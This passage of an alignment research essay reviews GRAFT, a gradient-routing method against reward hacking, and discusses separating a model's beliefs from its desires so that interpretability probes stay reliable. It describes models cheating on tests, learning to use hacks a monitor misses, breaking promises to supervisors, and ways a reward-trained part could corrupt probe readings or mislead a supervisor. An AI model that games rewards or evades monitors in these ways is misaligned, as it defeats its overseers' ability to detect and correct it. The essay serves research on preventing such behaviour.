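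Before the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the GRAFT model cheated blatantly on up to 38% of puzzles. Afterwards, it cheated in any way, blatant or not, on only 1.6%. It also solved more puzzles than the base model on a version that left no way to cheat. The researchers report an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points, but a table in their appendix gives solve rates of 79.2% for the GRAFT model and 60.2% for the base model, a difference of 19 points.

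To check that the routing was responsible, the researchers trained two adapters without the monitor and then deleted one. The resulting model solved about as many puzzles as the GRAFT model but still cheated on about 22%. Training only in the anchor environment, which consisted of other programming problems, didn't teach the model to cheat but improved its puzzle-solving only slightly.

The study also compared GRAFT with two methods that encourage a bad behaviour during training so that the model has less reason to learn it. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that permits or requests cheating, then removes it after training. Preventative steering instead adds a direction that the researchers associate with cheating to the model's activations, and also removes it after training. Both methods reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and both models solved fewer puzzles than the GRAFT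 model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to inoculation prompting, because the researchers didn't tune its learning rate separately as they did for GRAFT. When only half the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT at both reducing cheating and solving puzzles.

### Six small environments

The next experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple training environments. In one, the model answers questions about household objects. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and on some questions each of four filler words adds 0.1. The monitor detects only three of the four words. When flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to use the fourth word consistently. Across the six environments, the model still hacked the reward at high rates whether flagged answers were penalised or discarded, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining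 kinds of hacking.

GRAFT models also hacked before the deletion, but they did not learn to avoid the monitor. After the deletion, they hacked less than models trained with any of the other methods and did better at the real tasks than the base model.

The monitor had some influence on reward in these tests. The researchers struggled to design suitable anchor environments, so they used the same prompts with the forget adapter off and subtracted 2 from the reward of flagged answers. They did this for 128 of the 640 answers in each batch. The part of the model they kept therefore had some chance to learn what the monitor missed, though much less than under an ordinary penalty. Without the anchor updates, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the base model in a third.

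In a variation without penalties, the anchors were prompts that offered no reward for hacking. The models did not hack after the deletion, even with 16 ordinary answers for every anchor answer. However, their improvement on the real tasks may have come from the anchors, since training on the anchors alone often produced better performance.

GRAFT worked fairly well despite random monitoring errors. When the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could recognise, GRAFT often still reduced hacking substantially. At every rate tested, it led to less hacking than a penalty, though often with worse performance on the real task.

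GRAFT was less reliable when the researchers changed which kinds of hack the monitor caught. In an environment about adding numbers, they swapped the hacks the monitor caught with those it missed, and the GRAFT model then hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap made little difference in two other environments. Developers usually can't choose which hacks their monitor will miss, so this worrying result matters more than the reassuring one with random errors.

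### Learning from an agent that cheats

In the largest test, Qwen3-32B learned to imitate recordings of stronger models working on programming tasks over many turns. This test used no reinforcement learning. The stronger model cheated in half of the recordings. The researchers labelled a random fifth of the recordings with cheating and used them to train only the forget adapter. They trained both adapters on nearly all of the remaining recordings, about 44% of which also contained cheating. They used a random 1% of the remaining recordings as anchors, without removing those with cheating.

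The test covered 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling the models to look for ways around the checks. With the prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated. A model trained only on the honest recordings solved about as many tasks honestly as the GRAFT model, but it cheated on about 30% of tasks, as did the untrained model. A model with two adapters and no routing cheated on about 80%. Without the prompt, the differences were small. Most of the models cheated on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks than the GRAFT model.

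These results come from one training run per method. A model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 99 tasks without cheating. The researchers also point out that a model that refuses to cheat when asked to may be failing to follow its user's instructions.

Surprisingly, the GRAFT model cheated less than one that had never trained on cheating. Deleting the forget adapter can remove only what that adapter learned, and the frozen base model still contained whatever made it cheat on 30% of tasks. So the retain adapter must have learned something that reduced cheating or made the model ignore the request. Perhaps it learned to counteract the forget adapter while imitating honest recordings, and this effect remained after the deletion, but the researchers did not test this.

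### Why missed hacks might disappear too

The study proposes three reasons why the retain adapter might not learn missed hacks, even though these hacks earn full reward and update both adapters.

A model that already earns high reward from a hack the monitor catches gains little by trying another kind. This could explain why the model in the arithmetic puzzles almost never took up the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed. If so, GRAFT would work less well when missed hacks are easier to find or earn more reward than caught ones. This explanation can't account for the results for Qwen3-32B, which learned from a fixed set of recordings, or for the small environments where models kept trying missed hacks throughout training.

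The forget adapter might also act as an inoculation. If learning the caught hacks also makes the missed ones more likely, the model has less to learn when a missed hack occurs, and the update to the retain adapter is smaller. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes methods built on this principle, which put the unwanted trait in an adapter, freeze it, attach it while the model learns a task, and then remove it. Across nine setups, these methods balanced suppressing the trait with keeping what the model was supposed to learn better than inoculation prompting and several alternatives did, though the size of the advantage is uncertain. GRAFT did better than an adapter of this kind on Qwen3-32B, and the GRAFT researchers conclude that inoculation by a fixed adapter can't fully explain GRAFT's results.

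The last possibility is absorption, in which the update is as large as usual but mostly changes the forget adapter. The evidence for absorption is weaker in reinforcement learning than in the experiments on knowledge. In exploratory runs in small environments, gradient sizes differed less between the adapters than Shilov and colleagues had found for English and Spanish.

### What GRAFT costs and where it fails

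GRAFT often leaves a model worse at its real task than a penalty does. Honest answers update both adapters, so the forget adapter can learn useful skills that the model loses when that adapter is deleted. A model may also start hacking on every prompt, which leaves no honest answers for training to reward. This happened in a version of a sorting task where the prompts that rewarded hacking were hard to distinguish from the others. A penalty did slightly better there because it pushed the model to try sorting the numbers.

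The researchers therefore present the choice between GRAFT and a penalty as a trade-off. Developers with several monitors could use some to set penalties and others to route updates. In the small environments, a single monitor did both.

The experiments also have several limits. All the monitors used in reinforcement learning followed simple rules, whereas a company would probably use a language model, which might make different mistakes. The researchers chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. The reinforcement learning tests involved only single answers and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the test with Qwen3-32B, the researchers chose the labelled recordings at random, which a real monitor wouldn't do. GRAFT also needs some labels to begin with, though the study cites a concurrent blog post that explores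 doing without them by using directions in the activations to set the starting weights of two adapters.

### A goal, a habit or knowledge of how to cheat

Cloud and colleagues distinguish between capabilities and dispositions. For an agent that walks to a red tile, the capability includes recognising the tile and working out a path to it, while the disposition is what makes the agent take that path instead of another. The researchers expect dispositions to be easier to localise than capabilities, because good and bad behaviour often require the same capabilities. For example, a security researcher and a criminal hacker need many of the same skills.

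A disposition could be a desire or a habit that links a situation directly to a response without ranking outcomes. The forget adapter might have held a goal (such as passing the test by any means), a habit of cheating in certain situations, or knowledge of how to cheat.

A model with a general goal of passing tests should find new ways to cheat when the situation changes. To see how far the cheating carried over, the researchers gave the model trained on arithmetic puzzles two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, in versions that also allowed cheating. These were its average rates of cheating:

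| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, before deletion | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, after deletion | 1.2% | 9.9% |

On LeetCode, the model mostly cheated in a way that the arithmetic puzzles had not allowed, so the forget adapter had learned something more general than one way of cheating. Models trained on the puzzles with the other methods also cheated more than the base model on both sets. Training on the puzzles therefore caused the tendency to cheat elsewhere, and routing determined where the model stored it.

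But both sets of problems closely resembled the puzzles, with similar instructions and the same pair of files. The researchers also tried five versions that differed more. In one, the model still cheated on 40.6% of LeetCode problems before the deletion, compared with 12.3% for the base model. In the other four, its rate stayed within about two percentage points of the base model's. This looks more like a habit that depends on a familiar format than like a goal, although a model with a goal might also cheat less if the new format made it harder to see how.

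The small environments best support the explanation that the forget adapter stored knowledge rather than a desire. A model that uses a filler word to earn a bonus may have learned that the word earns the bonus. If the forget adapter stored that belief, deleting the adapter would stop the behaviour even if the model still wanted reward. This explanation works less well for the larger models, which could already cheat before they had adapters. That ability was stored in the frozen weights, so deleting an adapter could not remove it.

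Even with the base model frozen, we can't tell whether the model lost a desire for reward or a belief about how to get it. Freezing prevents training from rewriting facts stored in the original weights, but the adapters are in every layer and can change the activations that carry the model's beliefs. As with the man and his umbrella, the change in behaviour fits either explanation.

The GRAFT study doesn't test these explanations against each other, but an existing method might be able to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model on synthetic documents that make opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then measure how differently the copies behave. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour if it is pursuing the grader's approval, but not if it is acting out of habit.

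In one test, a model has to break a promise to its supervisor to complete a task. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a reinforcement learning run without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents claimed that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when they claimed that it rewarded honesty. For a version from earlier in the run, the rates were 40% and 24%. Other tests compared gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, with a version trained to reward hack. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred, and the version trained to hack shifted 86. Reward hacking can therefore come with something that responds to beliefs as a desire would, though the tests can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

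Researchers could run this test on a GRAFT model with the forget adapter on and then off. If the model acted on its beliefs about the grader only when the adapter was on, the adapter would seem to contain something like a goal. If the model cheated equally often whatever it believed about the grader, a habit would be more likely than a goal. If it still acted on those beliefs with the adapter off, the desire for reward would have survived in the rest of the model, and GRAFT would have removed only a habit or some knowledge of how to earn reward.

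## What it would take to route beliefs and desires apart

GRAFT updates different parts of a model depending on whether a monitor flagged the answer. In the comments on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Alex Cloud suggested selecting the part by the source of the update instead, so that rewards based on interpretability tools would change only the "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". If a probe for deception lowered an agent's reward, the penalty could then change the agent's preferences but couldn't directly change the states that the probe reads.

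Cloud added that it isn't clear that such parameters exist, or how to make them exist without making the model uncompetitive. He asked whether developers have to impose the structure during pretraining, or can use interpretability tools on a finished model to work out where to mask gradients. He also asked whether there is a robust way to do this that avoids optimising against interpretability "through a more circuitous route".

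As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the suggestion, so any account of how it would work must be inferred from how routing operates and from experiments run for other purposes.

### Correcting with documents instead

The reader who asked Byrnes about robustness proposed a way to avoid searching for the desire parameters. An interpretability tool would flag bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, and developers would then train the model on documents that represent the opposite. After catching a lie, for example, they would use documents that encourage honesty. The reader hopes that suitable documents would activate whatever parts of the network hold the desire. Influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a given output, might help developers write such documents.

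An update of this kind contains no information about how to fool the tool, because its direction depends only on the documents. But the tool still determines which behaviour gets corrected. A lie the tool misses gets the usual reward and triggers no such update, so reinforcement learning would make that lie more common, as in Byrnes's February 2026 note.

As with Anthropic's synthetic documents, it would also be unclear whether the training had made the model more honest or only made it believe it is honest. Developers could confine these updates to one part of the network, but they would have to know which part holds the desires, and the proposal was meant to make that unnecessary.

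### Sorting updates by their source

Researchers have routed data by topic or by flagged behaviour. Topic labels can't separate beliefs from desires, because believing that a door is locked and wanting it to be locked are both about the same door. Developers do always know, however, whether an update came from predicting something or from a reward. They could send the two kinds to different parameters:

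$$\Delta\theta_B \propto -\nabla_{\theta_B} L_{\text{pred}}, \qquad \Delta\theta_D \propto \Psi\,\nabla_{\theta_D} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here θ_B is the belief part, θ_D is the desire part, L_pred is the prediction loss, and the right-hand formula is the earlier policy gradient restricted to the desire part. This method needs no classifier, so it would avoid the problem of missing labels, which causes so much trouble when researchers route virology.

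Cloud's wording covers only rewards that come from interpretability tools. Ordinary rewards probably need the same treatment, because they can spoil a probe that plays no part in training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave models prompts that paired names with tasks, added distracting words and then asked for the task that went with one name. They fitted a probe to read the right answer from a base model's activations. When they applied it unchanged to later versions of the model, from successive stages of reinforcement learning on code, its accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. Probes that they refitted to each version fell only to 79.2%. The reward had nothing to do with the probe, yet training still made the old probe a worse fit. (This was a single training run, and another test in the same paper found no clear trend for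 refitted probes.)

Routing every reward to the desire part has a drawback, because the belief part could no longer learn from reward. Some skills that reinforcement learning teaches, such as debugging, depend on beliefs about how programs behave. The belief part would have to learn those beliefs by prediction, for example by predicting the output of each program before the agent runs it. Dreamer's world model learns from the agent's experience in much this way, but nobody knows how much skill a language model would lose by learning its beliefs only through prediction.

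Prediction also teaches a model about desires, which is another reason the sorting is imperfect. Alex Turner, one of Cloud's coauthors, pointed out in a 2024 talk that a network learning to predict text may also learn to model human psychology as part of its world model. Steele and colleagues found that, in five families of models, the ability to answer questions about a character's beliefs appears quite suddenly between 3 and 7 billion parameters. An experiment on a very small model could therefore make the separation look easier than it is.

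If the belief part already models people, the desire part might need to learn almost no desires. It could learn a signal meaning "act like this sort of character", and the belief part would work out what that character wants. Replacing the desire part would change the character, but the belief part would still contain everything the model needs to play the old one. A prompt could bring the old character back, much as a prompt got Qwen3-32B to cheat before anyone had added an adapter.

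### A mask doesn't stop information

Gradient routing changes the backward pass but not the forward pass. A desire part in an early layer can therefore alter the activations that reach a later probe, even if training on reward never updates the weights in between.

In the sales agent from earlier, freezing the belief weight u at 0.8 doesn't protect the belief if a desire adapter can change the weight's input. Suppose the adapter can add a number c to the evidence before u multiplies it, so that b = 0.8 × (1 + c). With c at zero, the probe reads 0.80. If the reading counts only as a reward, the gradient for c is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, so one update of the usual size moves c to −0.016 and the reading to 0.79. Training can repeat this small step thousands of times.

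GRAFT would have this problem if developers used it for beliefs and desires, because *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* puts GRAFT's adapters in every layer. The probe has to read from a path that the desire part can't write to. The simplest way to do this is to put the desire part only in layers after the probe. Developers could also copy Dreamer 4's one-way rule, which lets the part that carries the task read the world model's states but not change them.

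Developers could also take the reading from a second run of the model with the desire part switched off. This is like Goodfire's frozen copy, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) does something similar when it uses a probe to reward a model for writing training tasks. But the probe may then read activations that differ from those the agent acts on.

Even a well-placed probe can end up accurately reading a belief that no longer influences the agent. In an ordinary transformer, later layers still have access to much of the original input, so a large desire part could compute from that input whether the door is locked, without using the belief part's answer. Byrnes's toy model rules this out by making the desire part a simple weighted sum of beliefs, which can't form beliefs of its own. But a desire part that small might not be able to control a capable agent.

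The desire part can also influence the belief part through the text that the agent writes. A language model takes its own reasoning as input, so a desire part that learns to write "the door is open" puts that sentence into the belief part's input. Okcu and colleagues tested how strongly written reasoning can influence a model's moves in their maze. They combined the prompt from one decision with a stretch of reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. When they made the model choose at once, it gave the move that matched the reasoning an average probability of between 0.60 and 0.67, and the move that matched the prompt at most 0.17.

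Taking the reading at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, would avoid this. The probes were also more accurate at that point. They identified whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open in every new state before reasoning, but in only about 89% of cases afterwards. The drawback is that a long-running agent learns a great deal after its first prompt, much of it through actions driven by its desires.

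### Before pretraining or after

On Cloud's first question, there is little reason to expect that developers can find desire parameters in a finished model. Hase and colleagues' tracing results didn't show them where to edit a fact, and the parameters that reinforcement learning changes are scattered throughout the network. Cloud's team also tried applying Expand, Route, Ablate to pretrained models and couldn't get it to work.

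Roland and colleagues imposed their modules from the start of pretraining, and this worked well for topics. But with this approach, developers would have to repeat an expensive training run for each design they wanted to try.

GRAFT points to an approach that needs less compute, in which developers freeze a pretrained model, add new parameters and let reward change only those. The new parameters are then the desire parameters by definition. It would still be unclear whether they contain desires, and a frozen network that has learned to imitate people seems unlikely to contain only beliefs.

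### Keeping the beliefs up to date

A frozen belief part gradually becomes wrong. *EvoBelief* (2026) deals with this by keeping an agent's changing beliefs outside the network. A frozen language model supplies general expectations. One record holds what the agent believes about its current situation and resets after every episode. A second record, updated only when new evidence comes in, holds what the agent has learned about how the environment responds to its actions. This kind of belief store needs no gradient, but the frozen model still has to interpret it.

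The alternative is to keep training the belief part by prediction and check the probe regularly, because learning from text can change the probe's readings as much as reward does. In a different open model, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that fine-tuning on example responses raised probe accuracy from 78.7% to 95.3%, while the later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, made little difference. That change was an improvement, but a developer would have to check the probe to know that.

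The new evidence an agent gets also depends on what it does. If reports of an open door earn reward, the agent may learn not to look at the door. Its belief part will then get no new evidence about the door, and the probe will correctly read an outdated belief. Developers could have something other than the agent choose the actions in some episodes, or train the belief part on fixed recordings, as Dreamer 4 does. Either change would weaken one of the longer routes covered by Cloud's second question, but the agent could still come across a plan that the probe misses.

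Absorption could help or hinder the separation. Records of agents at work mix facts with preferences. If the desire part already encodes the relevant preferences, it may absorb most of what the model learns about those preferences from such records. But the desire part could also absorb facts. Suppose it has learned something useful about doors from reward, and it stays on while the model learns to predict mazes. The model's errors about doors will be small, so the belief part will learn less about them. Switching the desire part off during prediction training should prevent this, as Shilov and colleagues do with their forget parameters on labelled retain data.

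### An experiment

Researchers who route a topic to one part of a network can test the routing by deleting that part and checking that the knowledge is gone. Deleting the desire part, however, would leave a predictor with no agent to test. Cloud and colleagues also mention monitoring when a localised part becomes strongly active, but a desire part would presumably be active whenever the agent acted. A better test would replace one desire part with another.

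Okcu and colleagues' maze would be a good place to try this because it has only 142 possible states, so researchers know what is true in each one. They could add a second model as a supervisor and have the agent describe the door to it. The agent would earn 1 point for reaching the goal and 1 if its description led the supervisor to think the door was open. It would lose 2 if it said the door was open while a probe read "locked". An agent that honestly reported a locked door would miss the second point. It could get that point and avoid the penalty either by changing the probe's reading or by misleading the supervisor without saying anything that contradicts the reading.

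Three versions of the agent would start from the same frozen language model, with the same number of new neurons:

- **Routed.** New neurons before the probe learn only by predicting the next state of the maze. New neurons after the probe learn only from reward.
- **Unrouted.** The neurons are in the same places, but both signals train all of them.
- **Leaky.** The masks are the same as in the routed version, but some of the reward-trained neurons sit before the probe.

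Comparing the routed and unrouted versions would show what the masks do, and the leaky version would show how much of their effect depends on blocking information as well as gradients. Researchers should compare the versions at equal reward, because an agent that has learned less will also have drifted less.

**Drift.** The researchers would compare the readings with the true state of the door throughout training, using both the original probe and a refitted one. If only the original probe gets worse, the representation has moved; if both do, the information has become harder to read or has gone. They should also check separately whether the probe still ranks states correctly and whether its cutoff still works. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to bluff on problems whose answers it could not derive. In ten such runs, a probe fitted before training could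 still tell derivable problems from underivable ones 92% to 99% of the time. But its average score for underivable problems was now between +2 and +13, and the original cutoff counted any positive score as derivable.

In the routed version, reward cannot directly change the reading for a given maze, so an accurate reading would show little more than that the masks work. Any drift would have to come from the belief part's own training, including which states the agent chose to visit. The other two tests would therefore be more informative.

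**Swapping desires.** The researchers would train two agents from the same starting point, one to reach the goal and the other to fetch the key and avoid the door. Okcu and colleagues already have 38 questions about the maze, including what each move would do. The two agents' belief parts should give matching readings about these facts. After the researchers swap the desire parts, each agent should pursue its new goal competently. Its predictions about where it will go next should change, but its answers about walls should stay the same.

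In a maze where the agent has no key, the researchers would edit a belief by changing the agent's internal representation of the door from "locked" to "open". The agent should then stop looking for the key and head for the door, but its destination should still be the same goal square. If the edit also changed the destination, beliefs and desires would share more than the design intended.

A failed edit would be hard to interpret by itself, since the direction that Okcu and colleagues added to steer the model towards a chosen move worked no better than a random one. The researchers should also redraw the maze with the door open. If the agent responds to the redrawn maze but not to the edit, either the edit was poor or the agent has its own way of detecting whether the door is locked. Trying the same edit before reward training would help show which.

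The people in this debate have not made predictions about such an experiment, but their arguments suggest some:

| Position | Unrouted agent | Routed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz: training on a detector defeats it | Readings drift towards "open", and the agent still misleads the supervisor | The agent probably finds another way to mislead |
| Byrnes: the loop has to stay open | As above | Readings stay accurate and lies become rarer, unless the agent comes across a deception that the probe misses |
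| Byrnes's reader: useful beliefs stay readable | Readings stay accurate, because the agent needs to know about the door | Much the same as the unrouted agent |
| Cloud's caveat: separate desire parameters may not exist | No particular prediction | The agent earns clearly less reward, or fails the swap or the edit |

Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree least about the unrouted agent, so a result there would mainly test the reader's view. To decide between the two, researchers would have to look at what the routed agent tells the supervisor. It might say "I had no trouble with the door", which is true if it never tried the handle. The probe would read "locked", the agent's description would not contradict that reading, and the agent would get its point.
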